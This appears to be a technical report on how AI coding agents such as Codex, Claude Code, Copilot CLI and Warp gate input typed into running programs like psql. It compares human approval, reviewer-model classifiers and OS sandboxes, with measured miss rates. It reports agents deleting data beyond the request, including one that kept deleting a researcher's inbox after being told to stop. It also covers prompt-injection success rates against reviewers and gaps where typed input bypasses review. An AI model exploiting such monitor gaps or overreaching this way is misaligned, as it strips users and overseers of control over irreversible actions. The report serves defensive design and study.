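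Codex offered the same arrangement in the version that split `unified_exec` into two tools. With unified exec turned off, the model had a shell tool that ran a command and returned the result, but no tool for sending further input.

Copilot CLI users can choose this design by limiting the tools the model receives. In an example from GitHub's *Allowing tools*, the model gets `bash` and four tools for viewing, searching and editing files, but not `write_bash`. The user allows git commands but denies `git push`, and GitHub says the agent then cannot push. If the model had `write_bash`, that claim would also depend on whether Copilot CLI applies the rule to typed input, which is unclear from its list of permission patterns.

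Without an input tool, the agent has to pass instructions to a program in the launch command or in a file that the command names. To delete the old orders, it would have to use the one-shot `psql -c`, which a launch rule can check.

When an agent runs separate commands, it loses the program's state between them. In an open psql session, it can compare the number of deleted rows with its earlier count before choosing between `COMMIT` and `ROLLBACK`. With separate commands, each call to psql opens a new connection, so no transaction can stay open between calls. The agent must decide to commit before it sees the result, unless it writes the comparison into the command. The developer gets a more informative approval prompt, but the agent loses an easy chance to notice its own mistake. Some tasks, such as stepping through a program in a debugger, depend on open sessions even more.

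Warp keeps the input tool and gives it a permission setting of its own. The other products compare as follows:

| Product | Who can type into a running program | What the product checks | How long a grant lasts | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with unified exec | The agent, through `write_stdin` | The launch command. For input, that the program is open and can receive text; hooks intercept some calls | Approval of the launch in effect covers input until the program exits | Chen and colleagues' test, 2026; hooks documentation, May 2026 |
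| VS Code's integrated terminal | The user, and the agent through `send_to_terminal` | Terminal commands. NT Compatible reports a confirmation for input, but Microsoft states no rule | Once, for the session or permanently for commands; not stated for input | Versions 1.115 and 1.116, April 2026; documentation, November 2026 |
| VS Code's Copilot harness | Not stated for the agent | Terminal commands, though some read-only and sandboxed ones skip the user's rules | Once, for the session or permanently for commands | Documentation, November 2026 |
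| Copilot CLI | The agent, through `write_bash`, unless the user removes that tool | Shell commands. GitHub lists no permission pattern for input | For the session, if the user approves at a prompt | Undated documentation |
| Zed's terminal tool | Not the agent | The whole command | Until the user changes the rule in settings | Undated source code |

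## Human approval of each input

Warp has one permission for running commands and a separate one for typing into a command that is already running. A developer can let the agent start programs freely and still review everything it types into them. The second permission is named "Interact with running commands" in the Warp app and `write_to_pty` in the settings file of Warp's command-line agent.

### Warp's settings for typed input

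With Warp's `always_ask` setting, the user has to approve every write to a running program. With `always_allow`, the agent types without asking. With `ask_on_first_write`, or first-write approval, Warp asks about the first write to a process and then approves all later writes to the same process. If the agent quits psql and opens it again, Warp asks again because this is a new process.

The command-line agent also accepts `agent_decides`, which lets it act alone when it is confident and has it ask when it is uncertain. This setting is hard to rely on because the model that chose the input also chooses whether anyone checks it. An agent that has misread the task may be confident and wrong, and one that is following a planted instruction may see no reason to ask. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents and found a similar problem. With a permission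 set to "Needs approval", Claude's chatbot sometimes approved actions itself, including creating an email draft, without telling the user, whereas a user who picks `agent_decides` knows that the agent will skip some approval prompts.

By default, Warp's command-line agent always asks before it types into a running program. Its default for shell commands is `agent_decides`, so it might open `psql shop` without asking and then have to ask before each of the six inputs. Being stricter about input is sensible because opening psql doesn't delete anything.

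Users can also ask the agent to change its own permissions. The agent edits the settings file, and the program applies the saved change automatically. By default, the user reviews file edits first. A permissions edit deserves more care than most because changing `always_ask` to `always_allow` removes every later prompt about input.

### Counting the prompts

Suppose the agent starts one program and sends it *n* inputs, and the launch itself also needs approval. The number of prompts then depends on the rule for input:

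| Rule | Prompts for *n* inputs | Prompts in the psql session | What the developer sees in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch approval only | 1 | 1 | `psql shop` |
| First-write approval | 2 | 2 | `psql shop` and `\d orders` |
| Approval of every input | 1 + *n* | 7 | The launch command and all six inputs |

First-write approval adds one prompt, which is of little use in the psql session. The prompt shows `\d orders`, which only displays the table's definition. By approving it, the developer also approves the count, the deletion and the commit without seeing them. The verdict depends only on the launch command and the first input, so two sessions that share both get the same verdict even if their later inputs differ.

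The example is typical. Agents tend to inspect a program before they change anything, so the first input is often the least informative. It also comes before the agent has read any customer orders, so instructions planted in a customer's note would reach the agent only after the developer had answered the last approval prompt.

First-write approval is more useful when the developer starts psql and then brings in the agent. There is no launch prompt in that case, so the three rules produce 0, 1 and *n* prompts. Under first-write approval, the developer learns from the single prompt that the agent is about to type into a session they opened, perhaps with a password the agent never had.

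### Approving, refusing and taking over

Each time the agent proposes an action in an interactive program, Warp shows the agent's reasoning, a brief explanation and the proposed command. The user can allow it once, turn on automatic approval, or clear the proposal and ask for something different. In the command-line agent, Enter confirms most approvals, but requests to type into a running command use Ctrl+Enter. This should make it harder to approve an input by pressing Enter out of habit.

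The user can also take over and type into the same session. The agent stops typing, and the program stays open. After the `DELETE` statement, for example, the shop's developer could take over, count the remaining orders and send `ROLLBACK` if the number looked wrong. When the user hands control back, the agent continues from the program's current state. In the command-line agent, the user presses Ctrl+C to take control of a command the agent is running and Ctrl+G to hand it back. If the user started the command, Ctrl+C interrupts it instead.

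Sending the agent a message is a less reliable way to stop it. While the agent works in a program it started, Warp by default holds the user's messages until the program exits. If a developer writes "don't commit" while the agent is using psql, the agent could receive the message after it has committed and quit. Users can turn this queueing off, and it does not apply to programs they started themselves.

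Takeover works without approval prompts, but only if somebody is watching. Warp's *Agents 3.0*, the post that announced the feature, stresses that the agent works in the foreground, where the user can follow it and step in at any point. In the psql session, the user would have to step in between `DELETE` and `COMMIT`. If nothing makes the agent wait there, the user may have only as long as the model takes to write its next tool call.

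### What automatic approval changes

An option for automatic approval appears beside each request. Warp's guide to interactive programs describes it as approval for "similar commands in this session" but does not define "similar". Warp's guide to permissions gives the same keyboard shortcut for a mode that approves all of the agent's actions until the task finishes or the user stops it, so a cautious user should assume that the option does this too.

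In the command-line agent, automatic approval lasts for one conversation. New conversations start with it off unless the user launches the program with the `--auto-approve` flag. It is much broader than first-write approval, which covers one process, because it also covers file edits and new commands, including, by default, commands on the user's denylist.

A developer who starts with `always_ask` and turns on automatic approval at input *k* sees 1 + *k* prompts. If the shop's developer does this at the second input, after two harmless requests in a row, they answer three prompts. The agent can then delete the orders and commit without another prompt, even though the profile is still set to `always_ask`.

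### How much text to approve at once

Requiring approval for "each input" doesn't specify how much text counts as one input. Warp treats each write to the program as one input, and a write could contain a single key or a page of code.

In most programs, a single keystroke is too small a unit to approve. The shop's `DELETE` statement has 50 characters, and nobody could judge it from 50 separate prompts. In some text editors, though, single keys are commands, such as in vim, where pressing `d` twice deletes a line. Reviewing each key would be tedious there too, and the reviewer would learn far more by comparing the file before and after the edit.

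Lines are easier to read, but the program may not act on one line at a time. If the agent splits a psql `DELETE` statement after the table's name, the developer first sees `DELETE FROM orders`, which looks like a request to delete every order. The line that limits the deletion by date appears in the next approval prompt. psql doesn't run the statement until it receives the semicolon, so the developer has to remember the earlier lines when approving the last one.

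A complete statement is the natural unit to approve for SQL, but the harness has to work out where each statement ends. A semicolon inside quoted text, for example, does not end a statement. At a Python prompt, a loop typed over several lines runs only after a blank line. If the harness cannot find the end, it could still show the developer all the text that the program has received but not yet run.

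A pasted block can hold several statements and needs only one approval. If the agent sends `BEGIN`, `DELETE` and `COMMIT` together, the developer can read the whole plan at once, but no one can compare the number of deleted rows with the earlier count before the deletion becomes permanent. Sending `BEGIN` and `DELETE` as one block and `COMMIT` separately would be better, because it allows that check and still reduces the session from seven prompts to six. In general, a block should end wherever the next decision depends on the program's output.

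### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer first needs to see the exact text the agent will type, including whether it ends with a line break. Without a line break, a command normally waits at the prompt without running, and a later input of just Enter will run it.

The reviewer also needs the program's recent output. For example, `COMMIT` is reasonable after psql reports 4,120 deletions but alarming after it reports 90,000. In Warp, the user and the agent share a terminal, so this output is on the screen when the request appears. A harness that shows its requests in a separate window would have to copy the output there.

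The reviewer also needs to know the account and the host, and the launch command may not show either. For example, `psql shop` names a database, but psql can take the server and user name from settings elsewhere on the machine. Its `\conninfo` command displays both. In a shell, the reviewer also needs the current directory and, if the agent has used `ssh`, the name of the machine that will receive the text.

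Finally, the reviewer needs to know whether a transaction is open. Recent versions of psql show this in the prompt, which changes from `shop=>` to `shop=*>` after `BEGIN`. The asterisk is small, and a developer who is new to psql might not know what it means.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that permission prompts show whether and how the user can undo an action, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. In the psql session, the stronger warning belongs on `COMMIT`, even though `DELETE` looks more dangerous, because the developer can still undo the `DELETE` until the transaction is committed.

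The agent's own explanation of an input is a weaker guide. It can save time when the agent is working properly, but the same model wrote both the input and the explanation. If the model has misunderstood the task or is following planted instructions, the explanation may be wrong in the same way as the input.

### Why users should type passwords themselves

Approving each input does not make it safe for an agent to type a password. The model would still have to know the password, and the approval request would display it, although programs usually hide a password as a person types it. The harness might also save the password with the conversation. Michael and Roesner note that agents running on remote models send their input to the provider's servers.

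The user can take over at a password prompt, type the password and hand control back to the agent. When the user types into a running command, Warp's command-line agent forwards the keystrokes straight to the process, including answers to password requests.

After the user hands control back, the agent can read the terminal's current contents. A password typed at a prompt normally doesn't appear there, but a key pasted into an ordinary shell command stays visible.

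Once the user has logged in, the agent can use the session without knowing the password, so the later inputs still need review.

### How well people review

Asking a person to approve each input works only if the person notices bad requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 scripted actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The task required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for (overreach).

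Yan compared three designs. Participants in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Design | Participants | Average prompts | Average time spent | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
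|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 54% | 46% |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 40% | 67% |

Asking people to approve every action blocked the most overreach, but 40% still went through. The action most like the shop's deletion was permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which nobody had requested. Of the 34 people who were asked about each action individually, 12 allowed it. In the automated design, the model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, so a person had approved every one that went ahead.

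The group with rules did worst, largely because its rules rarely determined whether an action could go ahead. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and they approved most of the overreach that went ahead. Some approved an action when prompted even though they had earlier said the assistant should never take it. After adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). The gap with automated review was smaller and did not remain reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants reported similarly high control under all three designs, so their sense of control was a poor indicator of how well they were protected.

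The simulation had no real stakes, and a session of about 11 minutes is too short to show how weeks of prompts affect a person's attention. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, although the results were similar without them. Participants read plain-language descriptions, such as a sentence about deleting a timesheet. A developer would know more about databases than they would, but `COMMIT` is also harder to judge than such a sentence.

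Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests.

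In the same survey, 77% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 56% said they would never grant root or `sudo` access. These habits work well for launch commands, where the dangerous word is often visible, but less well for typed input. For example, `COMMIT` contains no word for deletion, and a command typed into an open root shell does not need `sudo`.

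These are self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it. The participants were volunteers, recruited partly through professional contacts and social media, so they may hold stronger views on agents than most developers. Neither this study nor Yan's tested input to running programs. The evidence suggests that a person who reviews every input will stop some bad ones, and will probably miss more of them as the prompts become familiar.

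### Reducing the number of prompts

One objection to requiring approval for every input is that people will stop reading the requests. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely inspect or control. They cite earlier research in which people overwhelmed by prompts granted more permissions than they should have.

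The time spent on approvals depends heavily on the session. Yan's participants spent about eight seconds on each decision when they approved every action. At that rate, the seven prompts in the psql session would take about 55 seconds, some 40 seconds more than first-write approval. That is a small delay for checking a permanent deletion. A debugging session with 200 inputs would take about 26 minutes of approvals, which few developers would tolerate. These figures are rough, because SQL may take longer to judge than the descriptions in Yan's study.

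Users can save their attention for the sessions that need it. Warp recommends `always_allow` for exploratory work and one-time approval for production systems. In the app, a developer can switch between a strict profile for production and a relaxed one for local experiments. The command-line agent currently runs only its default profile, so the developer would have to edit that profile's setting.

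One-shot commands also need fewer prompts. The shop's developer would approve three commands (for the table's definition, the count and the deletion) instead of answering seven prompts. However, the developer could not check the number of deleted rows before the deletion became permanent.

Yan suggests letting users confirm narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as allowing messages to one recipient but still requiring approval for new ones. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel. A harness could treat database sessions similarly, allowing routine queries and requiring approval only for changes. It would need to distinguish the two reliably, either by classifying the SQL or by having a reviewer model assess each input.

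With transactions, two prompts could be enough for the shop. The harness would ask about `psql shop`, let the agent look up the table, count the orders and delete them inside an open transaction, and then ask about `COMMIT`. First-write approval also takes two prompts, but here the developer can see the 4,120 deletions at the second prompt and still cancel them. The harness would have to confirm that the transaction was open, and would still have to ask about anything a rollback could not undo, such as a shell command run from psql. PostgreSQL also keeps the deleted rows locked until the transaction ends, so a colleague who tried to update one of those orders would have to wait for the developer to answer.

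Telling the agent to confirm before it acts is not an adequate substitute for requiring human approval of each input. Yan describes a safety researcher who gave an agent this instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

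## Review of each input by a second model

A reviewer model could check every input in a debugging session, even when there are too many for a developer to check without getting bored or exhausted. But it can check only what the harness sends it. Most harnesses send it launch commands and other tool calls, but it is unclear whether these include input typed into a running program.

### How the reviewer in Codex decides

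OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes using a separate Codex agent to answer approval requests that would otherwise wait for the user. These include requests to run a command outside the sandbox, reach a blocked network address, edit files outside the permitted folders and open a new website. The original agent keeps the same sandbox and approval policy. If that policy is set to `never`, there are no requests for the reviewer to answer.

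At the online shop, the command `psql shop` triggers a review because it needs the network. The reviewer gets the exact request and a compact transcript, which typically contains the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls with their outputs. It does not get the agent's hidden reasoning. It can run read-only checks to fill in missing context, though OpenAI says it rarely does.

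The reviewer then weighs the possible harm against what the user asked for. Its policy targets leaks of private data, searches for credentials, broad or lasting changes that weaken security, and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* that the reviewer may still approve a high-risk action if the user has sufficiently authorised it. Deleting 4,120 orders is irreversible, but the reviewer could reasonably allow it because the developer asked to delete old orders. That request would not justify deleting customer records as well.

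If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it refuses, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a materially safer approach or stop and ask the user. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex ends the agent's current turn. The user can respond to a refusal with the `/approve` command, which allows one retry of that exact action. Codex sends the retry back to the reviewer along with the user's approval, but the reviewer can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

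Codex reports a timeout separately, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. An early version of the reviewer blocked the action after any timeout, failed start or malformed answer. Blocking is cautious when a program is being launched, because nothing has happened yet, but it may cause harm in the middle of a session. If the review of `COMMIT` times out, the transaction stays open and the deleted rows stay locked until someone commits or rolls back.

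### Auto mode and Assisted permissions

Claude Code's auto mode reviews a wider set of actions than Codex does. According to Anthropic, the harness skips review for read-only tools, actions the user's rules allow, and file edits inside the project. All other tool calls go to a reviewer model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. A shell command that affects only the project therefore gets a review, whereas Codex would run it in the sandbox without one.

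The two products also treat broad launch rules differently. While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends any allow rule that would let arbitrary code run, such as one for every `python` command. Codex keeps such rules in force, and OpenAI warns that they "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard". The OpenAI employees who had allowed every command beginning with `python` had also, in effect, exempted those commands from review.

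Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding. Both stages see only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool outputs because planted instructions usually arrive in them. A separate scan checks those outputs for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what the agent reads.

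The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them. A request to delete orders placed before 2020 is much better than a request to tidy the database, because it specifies which rows to delete. The shop might also have to list its database server as trusted, because according to Anthropic the classifier by default trusts only the working directory and the remote copies configured for the current code repository.

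Anthropic says the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's consent. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. After other refusals, Claude gets the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns the user to manual approval, or ends the process if it is running without an interface.

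The equivalent in Visual Studio Code is a permission level called Assisted permissions. Microsoft says a language model judges each tool call and the user decides on any call it doesn't approve. When the model refuses a call, the user gets a prompt, whereas in Codex and Claude Code the agent usually has to try again. Assisted permissions works only in the newer Copilot harness. Microsoft's guide doesn't cover what the model reads or how often it is wrong.

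The editor's experimental risk badges give a model a smaller role because the user still makes every decision. Microsoft reserves the strongest warning for commands that may be hard to undo. A badge on `psql shop` could reflect the risk of opening a database connection, but not the risk of a `DELETE` the agent hasn't written yet.

### Which inputs the reviewer sees

The protection a reviewer gives depends on its coverage, meaning the share of harmful inputs it sees, and its accuracy, meaning the share of those that it refuses:

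```
P(reviewer stops a harmful input)
    = P(reviewer sees it) × P(reviewer refuses it, given that it sees it)
```

The second model's accuracy matters only for the inputs it reviews. If it reviews half of the harmful inputs and catches 99% of those, it stops about half of the total, which is fewer than a model that reviews all of them and catches 70%.

Codex's reviewer may well check none of the shop's six inputs. OpenAI says it evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, and typed input is not on the list of triggers. Chen and colleagues' deletion tests in an open shell are consistent with this.

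A later release may have changed this. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), approval notifications in version 0.168.0, from November, "distinguish terminal input from network access requests". This suggests that Codex can now ask for approval before it types into a program, at least sometimes. The release note doesn't specify when, or whether Auto-review can answer the request.

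On paper, Claude Code should have better coverage. Anthropic says auto mode sends the classifier every tool call that the harness hasn't already allowed, which would include calls that send input to a program. But Anthropic doesn't mention a tool for typing into a running program in its accounts of auto mode. If Claude used a shell command to pass text to an open program, the classifier would receive that command.

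Microsoft also says "each tool call", but doesn't specify whether that includes text the agent types into a running program through the Copilot harness's own shell tool.

| | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode | VS Code Assisted permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Requests that already need approval, mostly to leave the sandbox | Tool calls, except read-only tools, edits inside the project and actions under narrow allow rules | Each tool call |
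| What the reviewer reads | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and outputs | User messages and tool calls | Not stated |
| What follows a refusal | The agent finds a safer way or asks the user | The agent tries another way; repeated refusals bring back manual approval | The user decides |
| Whether typed input goes to the reviewer | Not on the list of triggers; a November 2026 release suggests that some input now needs approval | It should if the agent sends it by a tool call, but Anthropic describes no such tool | Not stated |

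The case for reviewing every input doesn't extend to passwords. GitHub (2026) announced in June that users of Visual Studio Code now enter passwords, PINs and verification codes directly in the terminal, and that the editor doesn't share them with the model. The April releases had left this open. A reviewer shouldn't see these secrets either, because reviewing them means disclosing them to a second model.

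### How accurate the reviewers are

Trębacz and colleagues published an illustrative snapshot of Auto-review's use inside OpenAI in April 2026. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for all 720 actions.

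These numbers are good evidence that the reviewer saves people time. They don't show how many of the 9,993 actions that ran were harmful. OpenAI also reports an "effective approval rate" of 99.93%, but that figure counts all actions in the sandbox as approved, though the reviewer never saw them.

The researchers built synthetic test cases to measure safety, because dangerous actions are too rare in OpenAI's own traffic. The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, refused 90.3% of the overeager actions, which were unintended data transfers, changes that weakened security, and irreversible operations. It refused 99.3% of the prompt-injection cases, in which planted text led the agent to run remote code, leak secrets or upload data.

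A result in a footnote is more relevant to the shop. When the researchers added destructive deletions and data tampering to the prompt-injection cases, the rate fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it judged them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. That is a fair defence of the reviewer in general, but whether losing some old orders is serious depends on the shop.

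Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overeager actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls, so adding the second stage blocks fewer ordinary calls but lets more overeager actions through.

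The sample of 52 cases is small, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger and then wrongly decided that the user had agreed to it. The same error could easily happen in an interactive session, where a request to clear out old orders could seem to cover a `DELETE` with the wrong date or on a related table.

Anthropic's newer results are more favourable. For its August 2026 announcement, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but auto mode's rate didn't fall. Yan found no such advantage for automated review in a much smaller study. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own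 at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than a developer connected to a live database.

The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database. Users choose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may give their agents different work, so the mode may not account for the whole difference.

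Outside tests have had mixed results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic strengthened auto mode, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The models also resisted nearly all the same attacks with permission checks bypassed, so their own resistance explains this result at least as much as the classifier does. In the same evaluation, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model using Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time.

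### Errors over many inputs

None of these rates comes from a test on typed input, so the calculations below only illustrate how errors add up. Suppose an agent sends a program five inputs, each harmful by itself, and the reviewer catches each one independently with probability 0.903. The chance that it catches all five is 0.903⁵, or about 60%, so it would miss at least one in about 40% of such sessions.

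A reviewer has more than one chance to stop harm that takes several steps. In the shop's session, the orders are permanently lost only if both `DELETE` and `COMMIT` get through. If the reviewer missed each one independently 9.7% of the time, it would miss both about 0.9% of the time. But the two decisions are unlikely to be independent, because a reviewer that misreads the developer's request as permission for the wrong `DELETE` will probably misread it the same way at `COMMIT`. The two reviews would therefore give more protection than a single review but less than two independent ones.

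False stops also accumulate over a session. If the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of harmless inputs, a session with 200 of them has two false stops on average and an 87% chance of at least one. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary tool calls, the average would be 0.8. Auto-review's false-stop rate is hard to determine. It accepted 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, but some of those approvals may have been mistakes.

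Because harmful inputs are rare, most stops would be mistaken even with an accurate reviewer. Suppose ten inputs in 10,000 are harmful. At the same illustrative rates, the reviewer would stop about nine of them, along with about 100 harmless inputs. These false alarms matter most in a design like Assisted permissions, where the user has to rule on each refusal and may well dismiss a real alarm after dismissing ten false ones.

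### What session history adds

A reviewer with the session's history can judge a `COMMIT` by the changes it would make permanent. Suppose the developer asked the agent to delete orders from before 2020. The reviewer can approve the `COMMIT` if the agent sent `BEGIN` and then a `DELETE` limited to those orders, and refuse it if the `DELETE` had no `WHERE` clause.

What the reviewer can detect also depends on whether it receives the program's output. Codex's reviewer receives relevant outputs, so if Codex sent it the `COMMIT`, it could compare the earlier count of 4,120 with the number of rows psql reported deleting. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive output, so it would see the same commands whether psql had deleted 4,120 rows or 90,000. But output can include a customer's note with instructions planted in it, which may mislead the reviewer as well as the agent. Anthropic's classifier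 also did worse on the overeager actions when it was given the agent's messages and the tool outputs.

The harness could instead look up a few facts and pass them on. Anthropic already does this for Git, which tracks versions of code. Before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the repository's current status. For psql, the harness could supply some of the facts a human reviewer needs, such as the number of rows changed and whether a transaction is open, without passing on any text written by a customer.

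Such facts would also help where the history has gaps. If the developer opened psql and changed some rows by hand before bringing in the agent, those changes may not appear in the agent's transcript, but `COMMIT` would still make them permanent. Long sessions can also leave gaps, because a reviewer can read only a limited amount. Releasebot lists a change in Codex 0.170.0 that reserves part of the reviewer's context budget for certain results. A `BEGIN` from 150 inputs ago might no longer be in the transcript, but the database still records that the transaction is open.

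Even a complete history of what the agent typed doesn't show everything it caused. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed a database migration that the user had requested, but the command also dropped three tables. The paper's own approver reads a short report of a command's effects, and it blocked this one because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. For SQL, an open transaction can give a reviewer a similar preview.

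The paper's approver took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, about the same as without the report. At that pace, reviewing 200 inputs would add roughly 11 minutes to a session, while a person working at the speed of Yan's participants would need 26 minutes.

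## Operating-system limits on a running program and its children

A person or a reviewer model has to understand an input before judging it. A sandbox instead restricts what the program can do after receiving the input, so nobody has to work out what the input means. The same restrictions apply whether the agent types one line of Python or a thousand.

### How the restrictions reach every input

A program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file, send data or start another program. Python code can delete a file in many ways, but almost all of them end in one of a few system calls, which the kernel can check without interpreting any Python.

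The harness restricts a process when starting it, and the process's children inherit the restrictions. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system launches each Codex command with reduced permissions, which pass to every descendant. If a Python prompt opens a shell and the shell runs Git, Git has the same limits as Python.

In the notation used for launch rules, input *i* has the effect E(s_(i-1), x_i). A sandbox fixes a set *A* of permitted operations at launch, and the kernel refuses any operation outside *A*, whatever the state and the input. The limit applies even to inputs the agent hadn't thought of when the program started. But *A* is the same for every input, whether or not the user wanted that input's effect.

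### Seatbelt, bubblewrap and seccomp

Codex uses different mechanisms on each operating system. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, the sandbox framework built into the system. Instead of running `python` directly, Codex runs a program called `sandbox-exec` and passes it a policy followed by the original command, as OpenAI describes in its source history. The policy is a short text. For the shop's project, a much simplified version might be:

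```
(deny default)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop"))
(deny file-write* (subpath "/Users/dev/shop/.git"))
(deny network*)
```

The first line denies everything that later lines don't allow. The fourth protects `.git`, the folder where Git keeps the project's history. Codex protects its own settings folder, `.codex`, in the same way. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) adds that Codex rebuilds the command's environment variables from a short list, so that passwords stored in the developer's shell variables don't reach the command. psql, for example, can take a password from such a variable.

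On Linux, Codex uses bubblewrap, which gives a process its own view of the file system. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, Codex first mounts the whole disk as read-only, then mounts the workspace on top as writable, and finally makes `.git` and other protected folders inside the workspace read-only again. Bubblewrap also separates the process from the developer's other running programs and, if the policy blocks the network, from the network.

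Codex also uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls, to restrict network calls. It sets the `no_new_privs` flag too, which stops a process and its children from gaining privileges when they start a program. `sudo` needs to gain privileges this way, so it can't open a root shell from inside the Linux sandbox. An agent that uses a root shell on a developer's Linux machine must be typing into one that was started outside the sandbox.

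Windows had no ready-made equivalent, so Wiesen's team created a special identity for the sandbox and gave it write access to the workspace. Each write by a sandboxed command has to pass two checks, one against the ordinary account and one against a short list of identities that includes the special one.

Some of these restrictions depend on what was on the disk at launch. A Codex user can hide files from commands with a pattern such as `**/*.env`, which matches files that often hold passwords. On Linux, Codex looks for matching files before it launches the sandbox and masks the ones it finds. If someone adds a `.env` file while a Python prompt is already running in the sandbox, the prompt can probably read it.

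### A Python prompt inside the sandbox

Codex's Seatbelt policy initially caused trouble for interactive programs because it blocked some of the calls that programs use to control a terminal. Codex's developers allowed those calls in *feat: update sandbox policy to allow TTY (#7580)*. They then asked the agent to start a Python prompt, keep it running and use it to calculate 1 + 1, which worked. Next, they asked it to use the same session to run a project command in a named folder, but that attempt failed. They didn't record the error, but a sandbox that blocks writes to that folder would produce this result.

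A longer session shows what the kernel checks. Suppose the agent starts Python in the Linux sandbox with `/home/dev/shop` as the workspace, and later types these lines:

```
open("report.txt", "w").write("4120")             # works
open("/home/dev/todo.txt", "w")                   # Read-only file system
import subprocess
subprocess.run(["touch", "/home/dev/todo.txt"])   # touch fails too
open("/home/dev/todo.txt").read()                 # works
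```

The first line writes to a file in the workspace. For the second, Python makes a system call to open `todo.txt` for writing. The kernel finds that the path is in the read-only part of the file system and returns an error, which on macOS would be "Operation not permitted". Python keeps running with its variables intact, and the agent reads the error like any other output.

The fourth line runs `touch`, a separate program, to update the same file's timestamp. `touch` inherits Python's limits on disk access, so it also fails. The last line succeeds because Codex by default lets commands read files almost anywhere. With the network blocked, the agent's code can't send the file's contents directly to another machine, but the contents do enter the conversation with the model.

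The agent can still do damage inside the workspace. It could delete every source file there, though the developer could recover any committed work from the read-only `.git` folder. It could also edit a build script. If the developer later runs that script in an ordinary terminal, the script will have the developer's full permissions, because the restrictions pass from a process to its children but not to the files it edits.

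### Network proxies

A complete network block stops the agent from installing packages or reading online documentation. As Daniel Vaughan notes, Seatbelt has no rules for domain names, so Codex can only use it to allow or deny all network access. To allow some sites and block others, Codex can send traffic through a proxy, a program that relays connections and checks where each one is going.

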